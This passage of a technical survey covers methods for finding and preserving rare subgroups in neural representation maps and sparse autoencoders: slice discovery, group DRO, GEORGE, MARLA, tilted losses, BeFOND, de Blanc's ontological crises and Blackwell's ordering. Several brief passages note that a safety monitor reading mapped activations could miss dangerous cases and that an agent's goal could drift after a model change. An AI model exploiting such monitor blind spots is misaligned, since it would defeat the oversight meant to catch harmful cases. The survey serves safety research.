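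The Spotlight, from d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, searches the model's own last hidden layer for a region with a high average loss. Each example gets a weight $k_i$ that falls from 1 at the centre $\mu$ of the region to 0 at its edge:

$$\max_{\mu,\,\tau} \; \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{with} \quad k_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \tau\|u_i - \mu\|^2\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S.$$

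Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $\tau$ controls the width of the region, and $S$ is its minimum size. In a model that classifies English product reviews as positive or negative, the method found a region of reviews written in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative.

The minimum region size is a serious limitation for rare categories. d'Eon and colleagues tried regions as small as 0.1% of the data, but the smallest contained too few examples for people to see what they had in common. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. If the dangerous subtype makes up 0.1% of the scans, it can supply at most a twentieth of the weight in a 2% region, so someone looking at 20 scans from that region would see about one case at most.

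### How often the searches succeed

Researchers measure success by planting a weakness in a model and checking whether a method finds it. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the planted slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In 35% of the tests with rare slices in photographs, it ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases. But these rare slices made up 1–10% of a class, so a subtype found in one abnormal scan in a thousand would be at least ten times rarer.

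In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) planted weaknesses by mislabelling every training image of a chosen kind, such as elephants with people. They compared four methods, including their own PlaneSpot, which compresses the model's vectors to two dimensions before clustering them. The table gives the average share of planted weaknesses that each method found:

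| Method | Simple synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

The drop is larger than it looks because Plumb and colleagues applied a more lenient standard to the photographs. On photographs, every method was worse at finding narrowly defined groups, which are also rarer. They all found a smaller share of a model's weaknesses when it had several. Many failures occurred because a method merged two or more true groups into one, so a method used to find merged categories can itself merge them.

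Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, report a newer comparison. Their models are *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict a list of named properties, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the label from that list. The CB-SLICE method clusters the model's mistakes by these predicted properties. For each known weak group, the score is the share of the ten most typical members of the best-matching slice that really belong to the group:

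| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 | GEORGE | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78% | 72% | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| CelebA | 92% | 63% | 55% | 49% | 0% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82% | 70% | 60% | 83% | 20% |
| Sums of two digits | 95% | 44% | 50% | 17% | 5% |

GEORGE is Sohoni and colleagues' clustering method, and HiBug2 tests combinations of properties that another model proposes. CB-SLICE does best overall, but it needs a list of relevant properties in advance, including 112 bird-part annotations for Waterbirds. If the list lacks the sign that distinguishes the dangerous subtype, CB-SLICE cannot describe that subtype directly.

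Ten typical members can also make a slice look better than it is. On an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds, 53% of the top ten images in Domino's matching slices belonged to the right group, but only 5% of all the images in those slices did.

CB-SLICE can also help locate a fault. In some slices, the model predicted the most relevant properties correctly but still gave the wrong label, typically because that combination of properties was rare in training. The fault was in the second part of the model, which had not learned to use the properties that the first part had predicted.

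### Whether people can use the results

A slice is only a set of examples, and a person has to work out what they have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested this step with 15 computer science students. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs on which an object detector often failed, and for each set described the kind of image that seemed to cause the failures. The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on the new photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on the object in general.

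The students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino's slices, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random sets of mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over the random sets was statistically significant. Three students looked at each slice, but all three described the same group for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot.

A slice that looked coherent was no more likely to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out only the failures within a group. If a detector misses 10% of zebras with people, a method that returns only the missed ones makes it look as if the detector misses every zebra with people.

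Chance alone also produces groups with high error rates. Suppose a network makes errors on 10% of scans, and someone divides 10,000 scans at random into 500 groups of 20. About six of the groups will have an error rate of 30% or more. Researchers should therefore fix a candidate slice's definition before testing it on new data. Mansouri likewise chose the group of waterbirds before scoring any of the edited images.

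### Which representation to search

A method that clusters only the mapped vectors cannot separate two categories that the map has merged. If scans of the dangerous subtype and mild abnormalities have the same mapped vector, every rule based on that vector puts them in the same cluster. Adding the model's mistakes to the search may reveal a cluster of abnormal scans that the network labels benign, but nothing in the mapped vectors would separate the subtype from the other missed scans in that cluster.

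Evidence from classifiers supports this objection. When Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino's clustering on photographs with different representations, vectors from outside models beat the trained classifier's own activations by nearly 15 percentage points, measured on each cluster's ten most typical members. The gap was much smaller when the weakness came from a spurious feature, which makes sense because a network that relies on a feature has to represent it. For rare slices of chest X-rays, the classifier's own activations did worst.

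PlaneSpot is a counterexample because it uses the model's own vectors and found more of the planted weaknesses than the other methods tested. The models in those experiments had learned to give wrong answers for the planted groups, so they probably had to encode what set those groups apart. A map that merges a subtype because the difference hardly affects its loss doesn't have to encode that difference.

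Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, cluster images by how much of each consists of coarse patterns and how much of fine detail, rather than by a network's vectors. They argue that training teaches networks to ignore variations in how an image was taken, so clustering the vectors can miss failures that those variations cause. In one collection of X-rays, a classifier for fluid around the lungs had an AUC of 0.645 on the worst cluster. When they grouped the same collection by age, sex or camera position, every group had an AUC between 0.824 and 0.863. Comparing the worst of several clusters with a few broad groups favours the new method, because small clusters can score badly by chance. But in a separate check, scores varied more between such clusters than between random groups of the same sizes.

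Other recent methods also use information from outside the model. *AIA²* (2026) clusters text by combining vectors from a separate language encoder with the model's predictions. CAPRA, the method in *Beyond Metadata*, estimates properties such as patient age or image quality from the image itself, and corrects these estimates with a small set of labelled images. On retinal photographs, its groups agreed with the property most closely tied to failures in 83.3% of cases, compared with 37.6% for clusters based on the images alone. However, CAPRA considers only properties that someone has listed, and it leaves out groups below a minimum size.

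Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering concepts that nobody has specified, even though simpler methods detect known concepts better. A dictionary trained on the sender's vectors could suggest categories to test on another map. But it can't reliably show which concepts it missed, because a concept that it merged with another has no entry of its own.

For a map between two networks, the natural place to search is therefore the sender's representation. One method is to cluster the sender's vectors and run the before-and-after probe test on each pair of clusters. With 200 clusters there are 19,900 pairs, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 1,000 of them by chance, so the flagged pairs need a second test on new scans. An adversarial test instead searches for two individual inputs that the sender places far apart and the map places close together.

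For an affine map $T(u) = Wu + b$, one can calculate exactly which part of each vector the map discards:

$$u_{\text{lost}} = (I - W^{+}W)\,u,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, which undoes $W$ as far as possible. If the map has merged two groups completely, all the differences between their vectors lie in this part. Clustering $u_{\text{lost}}$ removes the larger differences that the map preserved, which might otherwise dominate the clusters.

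None of this helps if the sender's vectors don't encode the category. The search then has to use the raw inputs or the vectors of another network, which may also fail to encode some distinctions.

### Sorting examples by error

It takes less work to calculate the map's error on each example, sort the examples by error and look at the worst ones. This requires no labels or clustering, and it works well if the map has moved the rare cases a long way.

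In the earlier example, the total variance is 100 and the map explains 95% of it, so the average squared error is 5. Suppose this ordinary error is spread evenly and independently over 50 directions. If the map merges the subtype with common scans across a gap of $\|\delta\|^2 = 10$, the average squared error on the subtype rises to about 15. Nearly all of the subtype's scans are then among the 1% with the largest errors, and someone who examines that 1% will probably notice them.

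With a gap of $\|\delta\|^2 = 0.5$, the average error on the subtype is only 5.5. Ordinary errors vary by about 1 from scan to scan, so only about 4% of the subtype's scans are among the 1% with the largest errors. In a set of 10,000 scans with ten cases of the subtype, the 100 worst scans would usually contain none of them. A probe that reads the error along the direction of the gap separates the subtype from other scans with an AUC of about 0.94, compared with about 0.63 for ranking scans by the size of the error. But training that probe requires labelled cases, which someone searching for an unknown category doesn't have.

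The top of the list also tends to fill with other problems. When d'Eon and colleagues sorted product reviews by loss, almost all of those with the highest loss were mislabelled, such as a review labelled four or five stars that complained "one star is too high". The Spanish reviews that the Spotlight found did not stand out in that list.

Sorting by the change in the receiver's output, rather than by the error in its vectors, can catch a small displacement that matters in the later layers. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, use output probabilities in a similar way to find where two language models differ. For each word in a large collection of text, they combine a 768-number vector from a separate encoder with the probabilities that the two models gave the word. They then use a sparse autoencoder to find recurring contexts in which one model does better. The 768 numbers would otherwise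 dominate the squared error, so they scale up the two probabilities until these make up 70% of the input's total magnitude.

The method found differences even between models with nearly identical average performance. It could also compare a language model running normally with the same model running on mapped activations, which would show the contexts where the map does the most damage. This comparison would miss any distinction that the later layers ignore, even one that a safety monitor reading the mapped vectors depends on.

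## Can a map be trained to keep rare distinctions?

After finding a weak subgroup, a researcher can try to train the map to keep it separate. Some methods need a group label on every training example, while others need only the ordinary training data.

### Training on the worst group

If every training example has a group label, training can minimise the largest group loss instead of the average. Sagawa and colleagues study this objective, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO):

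$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \hat{L}_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\hat{L}_g$ is the mean training loss of group $g$. The frequencies $p_g$ no longer appear.

The worst group can change from one step to the next, which makes training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight $q_g$ that changes gradually. At each step, the algorithm picks a group at random, draws an example from it and computes the loss $\ell$. It then makes two updates:

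$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell} \;\text{ (then rescale all weights to add up to 1)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell,$$

where $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Suppose a common and a rare group start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.1 and 2, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. After ten draws from each group, the rare group's weight has risen from 50% to 87%. It would rise just as fast if the group made up a millionth of the data.

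In the scan example, suppose a map has room for only one of two perpendicular directions. The first is the gap between the subtype and the common scans, with $\|\delta\|^2 = 10$. Along the second, all scans vary with variance $v$. Under the average loss, the map keeps the gap only if $v$ is below 0.00999, while under group DRO it keeps the gap if $v$ is below 2.5. The group DRO threshold is 2.5 because a map that drops the gap does best for the worse-off group by putting both groups at the midpoint, where each has a squared error of $10/4 = 2.5$. The average loss would have the same threshold if the two groups were equally common.

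If $v$ is above 2.5, group DRO still merges the two groups, but it moves the merged vector from near the common scans to the midpoint between the groups. If the map otherwise explains 95% of the variance, this lowers the figure to 92.5%, and a probe still cannot find the subtype. The worst-group loss can therefore fall even when the distinction is lost, so the before-and-after probe test is still needed.

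### Why large networks need regularisation

Under the usual training settings, group DRO did little for most of the large networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained. As with the average loss, the networks fitted nearly every training example, so the training losses of all groups fell to nearly zero and left nothing to correct. Group DRO worked much better when a strong weight penalty or an early end to training stopped the networks from fitting everything. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images:

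| Training settings | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Training with the average loss leaves the remaining training errors in the rare groups, and group DRO prevents this. On the text dataset MultiNLI, group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% with the average loss to 77.7%, but a stronger weight penalty did not help.

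Models also overfit small groups more than large ones. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant. A group a hundredth the size of another gets ten times the correction. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they set $C$ too high, the small groups improved and the large ones got worse.

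These experiments all used classifiers. A stitching layer or sparse autoencoder usually cannot reproduce its training vectors exactly, so its group losses stay above zero, and group DRO may need less extra regularisation than it does with classifiers.

A simpler alternative is to draw training examples from every group equally often. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO, which adjusts its group weights according to the losses, reached 77.7%.

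Neither method directly protects a group that is missing from the list. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any division of the data contains at least one group whose omission has one of two consequences: either ordinary training already minimises the worst loss over the remaining groups, or some solution to group DRO is worse for the omitted group than ordinary training. The theorem does not show that harm is common. In one of their experiments, on online comments that mention various identities, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst of all the groups from 48.0% to between 62.9% and 66.7%, even though they labelled only one identity at a time.

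### Clusters in place of labels

When nobody has labelled the groups, clusters can stand in for them. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, do this with GEORGE, the clustering method mentioned earlier:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the coarse labels.
2. Record the vector from its last hidden layer for each training example, and compress these vectors to fewer dimensions.
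3. Cluster the compressed vectors separately within each class. A measure of how well the clusters separate determines their number, and a second round of splitting looks for small clusters that the first round missed.
4. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.
5. From the versions saved during training, keep the one with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

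The second round of splitting is important for rare subgroups because standard methods such as k-means often missed even well-separated small clusters.

GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The largest gain that Sohoni and colleagues report was also on Waterbirds, from 60.7% with ordinary training to 83.3% with GEORGE, when they chose the saved version of the model using validation data in which the rare groups were more common. GEORGE brought no clear benefit on photographs of skin lesions.

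The method works only if the vectors already separate the subgroups. Sohoni and colleagues point out that if two subgroups of a class have the same distribution of vectors, a classifier must perform equally well on both. A large difference in accuracy therefore implies some separation, but the separation may not be enough for clustering. On CelebA, one cluster contained most of the blond men, but they made up only about 14% of its members. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered vectors from a separate pretrained image model instead, that share rose to 93%. Worst-group accuracy then reached 87.3%, close to the 89.3% that group DRO achieved using the true groups. On the other datasets, the network's own vectors worked better.

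Recent results also show that the choice of clustering signal matters. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, a method that clusters images by the pixels that influenced the network's decision. SpRAy produced usable group labels on some datasets but no reliable ones on CelebA. *AIA²* reports that, on two text datasets, clustering on both a text's meaning and the model's predictions gave worst-group scores 1.3 to 4.3 points higher than clustering on either alone.

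GEORGE's approach could be applied to a map between two networks by clustering the sender's vectors and fitting the map with group DRO on those clusters. A rare subtype with its own cluster would then count as much as any common type. But if it shared a cluster with 99 times as many other scans, it would still have only 1% of the weight in that cluster's loss.

### Correcting the directions where errors concentrate

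Gourabathina and colleagues developed a method that needs neither group labels nor clusters. They first called it LEIA, in *Robustness Beyond Known Groups with Low-rank Adaptation* (2026), and later renamed it MARLA. It freezes a trained classifier and learns a small correction to its output from examples set aside for this purpose. If the classifier gives the correct label of example $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the example gets the weight

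$$\mu_i = \frac{e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma(1-p_j)}}.$$

With $\gamma = 5$, an example with $p_i = 0.1$ counts about 86 times as much as one with $p_i = 0.99$. The method then finds the $k$ directions along which the weighted vectors vary most. If these directions form the columns of a matrix $V$, the corrected class scores are

$$s(x) + A^{\top}V^{\top}u,$$

where $s(x)$ are the original scores, $u$ is the vector from the last hidden layer, and $A$ is the only part that training changes.

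Gourabathina and colleagues tested the choice of directions on artificial data in which each of several rare subgroups needed its own direction. Worst-group accuracy recovered once $k$ reached the number of subgroups. With the directions of largest ordinary variance instead, worst-group accuracy did not improve for any $k$.

They used no group labels for the following results, not even to choose the settings:

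| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, MARLA | Average, ordinary training | Average, MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 57.6% | 82.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 91.4% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 69.7% | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| Intensive care records | 72.1% | 78.2% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 41.7% | 75.3% | 88.6% | 79.6% |

On the chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose by almost 34 points, but average accuracy fell by nine. Refitting the last layer with balanced classes gave nearly the same result, with worst-group accuracy of 74.6% and average accuracy of 79.3%. Most of the original problem on this dataset may therefore have come from class imbalance rather than hidden subgroups.

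MARLA cannot recover a feature that is missing from the classifier's vectors. A version for maps could replace $1 - p_i$ with the reconstruction error, but small gaps barely raise that error.

### Retrieving text about rare concepts

Someone training a sparse autoencoder may know what subject the rare concepts belong to without having labels for them. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) use this knowledge to choose the training data. They start with a small sample of text on the subject, search a large corpus for similar passages, and continue training a general-purpose autoencoder on what they find. They call the result a specialised sparse autoencoder.

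If the retrieved text makes up 1% of the corpus and includes every mention of a concept, the concept is 100 times as frequent in that text as in the full corpus. The average saving from giving it a latent, $p(a - \lambda/2)^2$ in the earlier calculation, is also 100 times as large.

In one experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text. They then used this text to train a dictionary of 16,384 latents for the language model Gemma 2B. Retrieval by similarity of meaning worked better than retrieval by keywords, especially when they tested the dictionary on a different kind of physics text.

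They counted a token as covered if it was among the ten tokens that at least one latent's decoder vector most strongly promotes in the model's output. The specialised dictionary covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than a dictionary given the same amount of extra training on general web text. Both used the ordinary average loss, so the difference came from the data. The measure is indirect, because a latent that promotes a word does not necessarily detect the corresponding concept in the input.

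### The test on biographies

Muhamed and colleagues also tested specialised autoencoders on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. They then used autoencoders to find the latents most responsible for the reliance on gender, switched these off, and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Accuracy on the worst of these four groups was 24.4% before the intervention. Afterwards it depended on the dictionary:

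| Dictionary | General autoencoder | Specialised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full size, classifier then retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One eighth of the latents | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One eighth, classifier then retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

The paper's main result, in the first row, is a rise of 12.5 percentage points. It also came from training with the ordinary average loss, and almost all of it disappears when both classifiers are retrained. The gains for the small dictionary are much larger and remain after retraining. This fits the earlier account of limited capacity, since the choice of training text matters more when latents are scarce.

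Gender is not a rare concept in biographies, so the experiment shows that training on the right subject helps, but not that it recovers rare concepts. The experiment also relied on group labels, because Muhamed and colleagues used balanced data to choose which latents to switch off and how many.

### The tilted loss

Muhamed and colleagues also tried a different objective, which gives extra weight to examples with large errors. For a batch of $N$ examples with losses $\ell_i$, the *tilted loss* is

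$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\,\ell_i}\right).$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose map A has a loss of 1.1 on each of 1,000 examples, while map B has a loss of 1 on 999 of them and 9 on the last:

| Tilt $t$ | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (average) | 1.100 | 1.008 |
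| 0.1 | 1.100 | 1.012 |
| 1 | 1.100 | 2.381 |
| 10 | 1.100 | 8.309 |
| Very large (maximum) | 1.100 | 9.000 |

Map B has the lower average loss, but map A has the lower tilted loss even at $t = 1$. During training, each example's gradient gets a weight proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$. With $t = 1$, the one bad example in map B gets 75% of the total weight instead of 0.1%.

In a small test, Muhamed and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 64 latents on a language model for children's stories. They trained one with the average loss and the other with $t$ set to a billion, which in effect minimised the largest loss in each batch. The second dictionary had a lower maximum error and lower errors on rare tokens, but a slightly higher average error. When they trained specialised physics dictionaries with the tilted loss, rare tokens made up a larger share of the covered tokens, and the share grew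 with $t$. They scaled each dictionary's total coverage to 1 for this comparison, so part of the increase could have come from reduced coverage of common tokens.

The tilted loss gives more weight to large errors, whether or not they come from rare inputs. The earlier map had an ordinary squared error of 5, spread evenly over 50 directions and normally distributed. With $t = 1$, a merged subtype that makes up 0.1% of the data gets more than 99% of the total weight if $\|\delta\|^2 = 10$, but only about 0.2% if $\|\delta\|^2 = 0.5$. A larger $t$ would concentrate training on the scans with the largest errors, but few of those belong to the subtype when the gap is this small. The difference loss in Delta-Crosscoder, described earlier, is better suited to small gaps.

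### Making rare latents learn as fast as common ones

The remedy for slow learning is to change the optimiser rather than the loss. The gradient for a latent's decoder vector is proportional to how often the latent is active, so rare latents learn slowly. In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues introduced BeFOND, a sparse autoencoder whose training rule corrects for this with a *natural gradient*. Unlike the ordinary gradient, it measures the size of a step by how much the model's predicted distribution changes, not how much the parameters change.

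Let $\Phi$ be the matrix of decoder vectors, $\Phi^*$ its best value for the current batch, and $E$ a matrix that records how often latents are active, alone and together. With the latents' activations held fixed, the two rules change $\Phi$ at the rates

$$\text{ordinary: } -\eta\,(\Phi - \Phi^*)\,E, \qquad \text{natural: } -\eta\,(\Phi - \Phi^*).$$

For a single isolated latent, $E$ is its frequency, and the natural gradient divides it out. The cancellation is exact only if the model's prior for how often latents are active, alone and together, matches the batch. Both rules lead to the same $\Phi^*$, so the natural gradient speeds up learning without changing which solution is best. It therefore does not help if the dictionary has too few latents.

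Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on 768-dimensional artificial vectors made from 16,384 known features, with one latent available for each feature. They scored detection of the rarest quarter of features with F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of detections that are correct. BeFOND scored 0.952, while six other methods scored between 0.187 and 0.824. The best of three baselines modified to prevent inactive latents scored 0.846.

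The natural gradient is only one reason for this result. BeFOND also computes activations differently, revising them repeatedly so that a latent that explains part of the input reduces the evidence for overlapping latents. In separate comparisons, the full method reached an F1 of 0.280 on rare features after 1,000 updates. Two versions with ordinary gradients each scored lower even after 100,000 updates, although Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately.

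On activations from Gemma 2 2B, with 524,288 latents, BeFOND's best single latents classified text with 78.9% accuracy over 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for a standard method trained on the same amount of text. Kantamneni and colleagues collected these same 113 tasks without regard to rarity, so the result does not show whether BeFOND finds more of the rare concepts in a real model. BeFOND also needs more compute for each input because of its repeated revisions.

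### Noise, false alarms and missing cases

A large error can mean that training has neglected an example, or that no map could get it right. Suppose 1% of examples are mislabelled and 0.1% belong to a rare subtype, and both have a loss of 5 while all others have a loss of 0.1. Under a tilted loss with $t = 1$, the mislabelled examples get 54% of the total weight and the subtype gets 5%. Group DRO has a similar problem if one group's labels are mostly noise, since that group keeps the highest loss whatever the model learns. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss for each group, as in the excess loss described earlier, would help, but it requires estimating that loss first.

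Training more heavily on errors can also damage a model that was working well. Gourabathina and colleagues tested a method called Just Train Twice on hospital records of patients with acute heart disease. As Jo and colleagues describe it, the method finds the examples that a first model gets wrong and repeats them in the training data for a second model. When the settings were chosen without group labels, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.3% to 67.2% and average accuracy from 95.1% to 74.7%.

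Maps fitted to vectors do not need labels, but corrupted or unusual inputs can cause the same problem as mislabelled ones. For example, a few damaged scans with very large errors could dominate a tilted loss.

Better coverage can also make a sparse autoencoder's latents less specific. Muhamed and colleagues found that latents trained with the tilted loss responded to a wider range of inputs. They describe this as higher recall but lower precision, meaning that the dictionary misses fewer rare concepts but gives less exact control over each one. If a concept appears in one of every 100,000 tokens, a latent that also responds to 1% of other tokens would produce about 1,000 false positives for every true one.

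None of these methods can preserve a distinction if the fitting data contain no evidence of it. Retrieval can fail in the same way if the initial sample represents the subject poorly or the corpus has no relevant text. Even a subtype that is in the data may be missing from most batches. One that occurs once in 100,000 inputs is absent from about 99% of batches of 1,024 inputs, and no weighting or optimiser can extract information about it from those batches.

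A weight penalty makes a subtype's absence from the fitting data more harmful. The ridge penalty described earlier shrinks the map's weights to zero along any direction in which the fitting data do not vary. If only the missing subtype differs from other scans in that direction, the map will merge it with them from the first case. Preventing this requires fitting data that include some cases of the subtype, or other inputs that vary in the same direction.

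## What would a lost distinction cost a system that relies on the map?

The harm from a lost distinction depends on how people or programs use the map's output. A monitor may miss a dangerous case. An agent that plans ahead may pursue a goal that no longer refers to what its designers meant.

### Carrying a goal from one world model to another

A planning agent needs a model of its environment and a goal stated in the terms of that model. Replacing the model can leave the goal undefined. De Blanc (2011) calls this problem an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. For example, an agent might have to keep a room at a certain temperature, with a model that defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer basic objects and may not appear in the model at all.

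De Blanc's proposed solution is a fitted map between models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ lists the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix $A$ lists the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The map $\phi$ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The goal is a *utility function* $U$, which gives every old state a number, and the utility of a new state is the average of $U$ over its distribution. A second map, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse, leads from old states to new ones. De Blanc chooses both maps to minimise

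$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}),$$

where $D$ measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), added up over the states. Every state counts equally, however rarely the agent visits it. The utility function does not appear in the formula, so the best map is the same whatever the agent values.

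De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. Its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then learns that the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten runs, the map matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle location about equally between the two old middle ones, so the agent still heads for the right end. This case is easy because the goal has its own sensor reading. If the goal had been the second location from the left, the new middle location would have received about half of the goal's utility.

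A goal is harder to carry over to a new model when it distinguishes states that produce the same sensor readings. Suppose a tank is either sealed or leaking, and its gauge reads the same in both states. Each step with a leak has a utility of −10,000. Whatever the tank's previous state, it leaks in 0.1% of steps if the agent leaves it alone and never leaks if the agent services it. The agent then adopts a simpler model with a single state, "tank in use", which predicts the gauge equally well.

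The best map sends "tank in use" to "sealed" with probability 0.9995 and to "leaking" with probability 0.0005, and the total error in de Blanc's formula is only 0.002 bits. The translated utility of "tank in use" is −5 whether or not the agent services the tank, so servicing, which was worth 10 per step under the old model, is worth nothing under the new one.

No map could have preserved the goal here, because the new model has no state for a leak. A map can also fail when both models have both states. Suppose a vault contains either a painting or a perfect copy, the sensor readings are the same either way, and no action changes which one is there. A map that matches painting to painting and copy to copy has zero error, and so does a map that swaps them.

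*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when translation between two agents is certain to succeed. The agents make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, each of which must account for everything the observations have in common. One agent's variable is certain to be a function of the other's, whichever variable the other uses, exactly when it can be determined from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition, because any sufficiently large part of the gas reveals it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this result a first answer to the question of whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours cannot express. The leak does not meet the condition, because the gauge readings do not determine it.

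The theorem also holds approximately, but the error it tolerates is an average over all cases. Wentworth and Lorell measure this error as the entropy that remains in one agent's variable once the other agent's variable is known. A variable that records a leak in 0.1% of cases has only 0.011 bits of entropy, so a guarantee that tolerates an error of 0.02 bits would still hold if the translation lost the leak completely.

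### What a leak flag is worth

Now suppose a new detector sets a flag whenever the tank leaks. The agent can no longer prevent leaks by servicing the tank, but it can raise an alarm for 50, which avoids the loss of 10,000. Leaks still occur in 0.1% of steps. With the flag, the agent raises the alarm only when there is a leak, at an expected cost of $0.001 \times 50 = 0.05$ per step. Without the flag, the best policy is never to raise the alarm, which has an expected cost of 10 per step, compared with 50 for always raising it. The flag is therefore worth 9.95 per step, although it carries only about 0.011 bits of information.

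A flag that shows whether the day or night shift is on duty carries 1 bit if the shifts are equally long. That is about 88 times as much information as the leak flag carries, but the shift flag makes no difference to the agent's costs. A map with room for only one flag, trained to minimise the log loss on both, would keep the shift flag and drop the leak flag.

The information in the leak flag depends only on how often leaks occur. Its value also depends on the harm they do:

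| Cost of a leak without an alarm | Best cost per step without the flag | Cost per step with the flag | Value of the flag | Information in the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.011 bits |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 9.95 | 0.011 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 49.95 | 0.011 bits |

When a leak costs 40, the alarm costs more than the leak, so the agent ignores the flag. When a leak costs a million, an agent without the flag has to raise the alarm at every step. A map that drops the flag could therefore be harmless in one plant and ruinous in another, even though its score is the same in both.

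### Blackwell's ordering of information sources

In 1953, the statistician David Blackwell published a theorem on when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every purpose. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains it using the idea of *garbling*. Source B is a garbling of source A if someone could produce B's output from A's, perhaps by adding random noise, without looking at the world again. A is at least as good as B for every utility function and every distribution of states exactly when B is a garbling of A. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) still treats this as the standard way to compare how useful sources are.

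A mapped vector $T(u)$ is a garbling of the original vector $u$, so an ideal decision-maker never does worse with the original. If the original's information about the world can't be reproduced from the mapped vector, the mapped vector is strictly worse for at least one decision. Both results assume that the decision-maker can apply any rule. A map can still help a limited reader, such as a linear probe, by making information easier to use.

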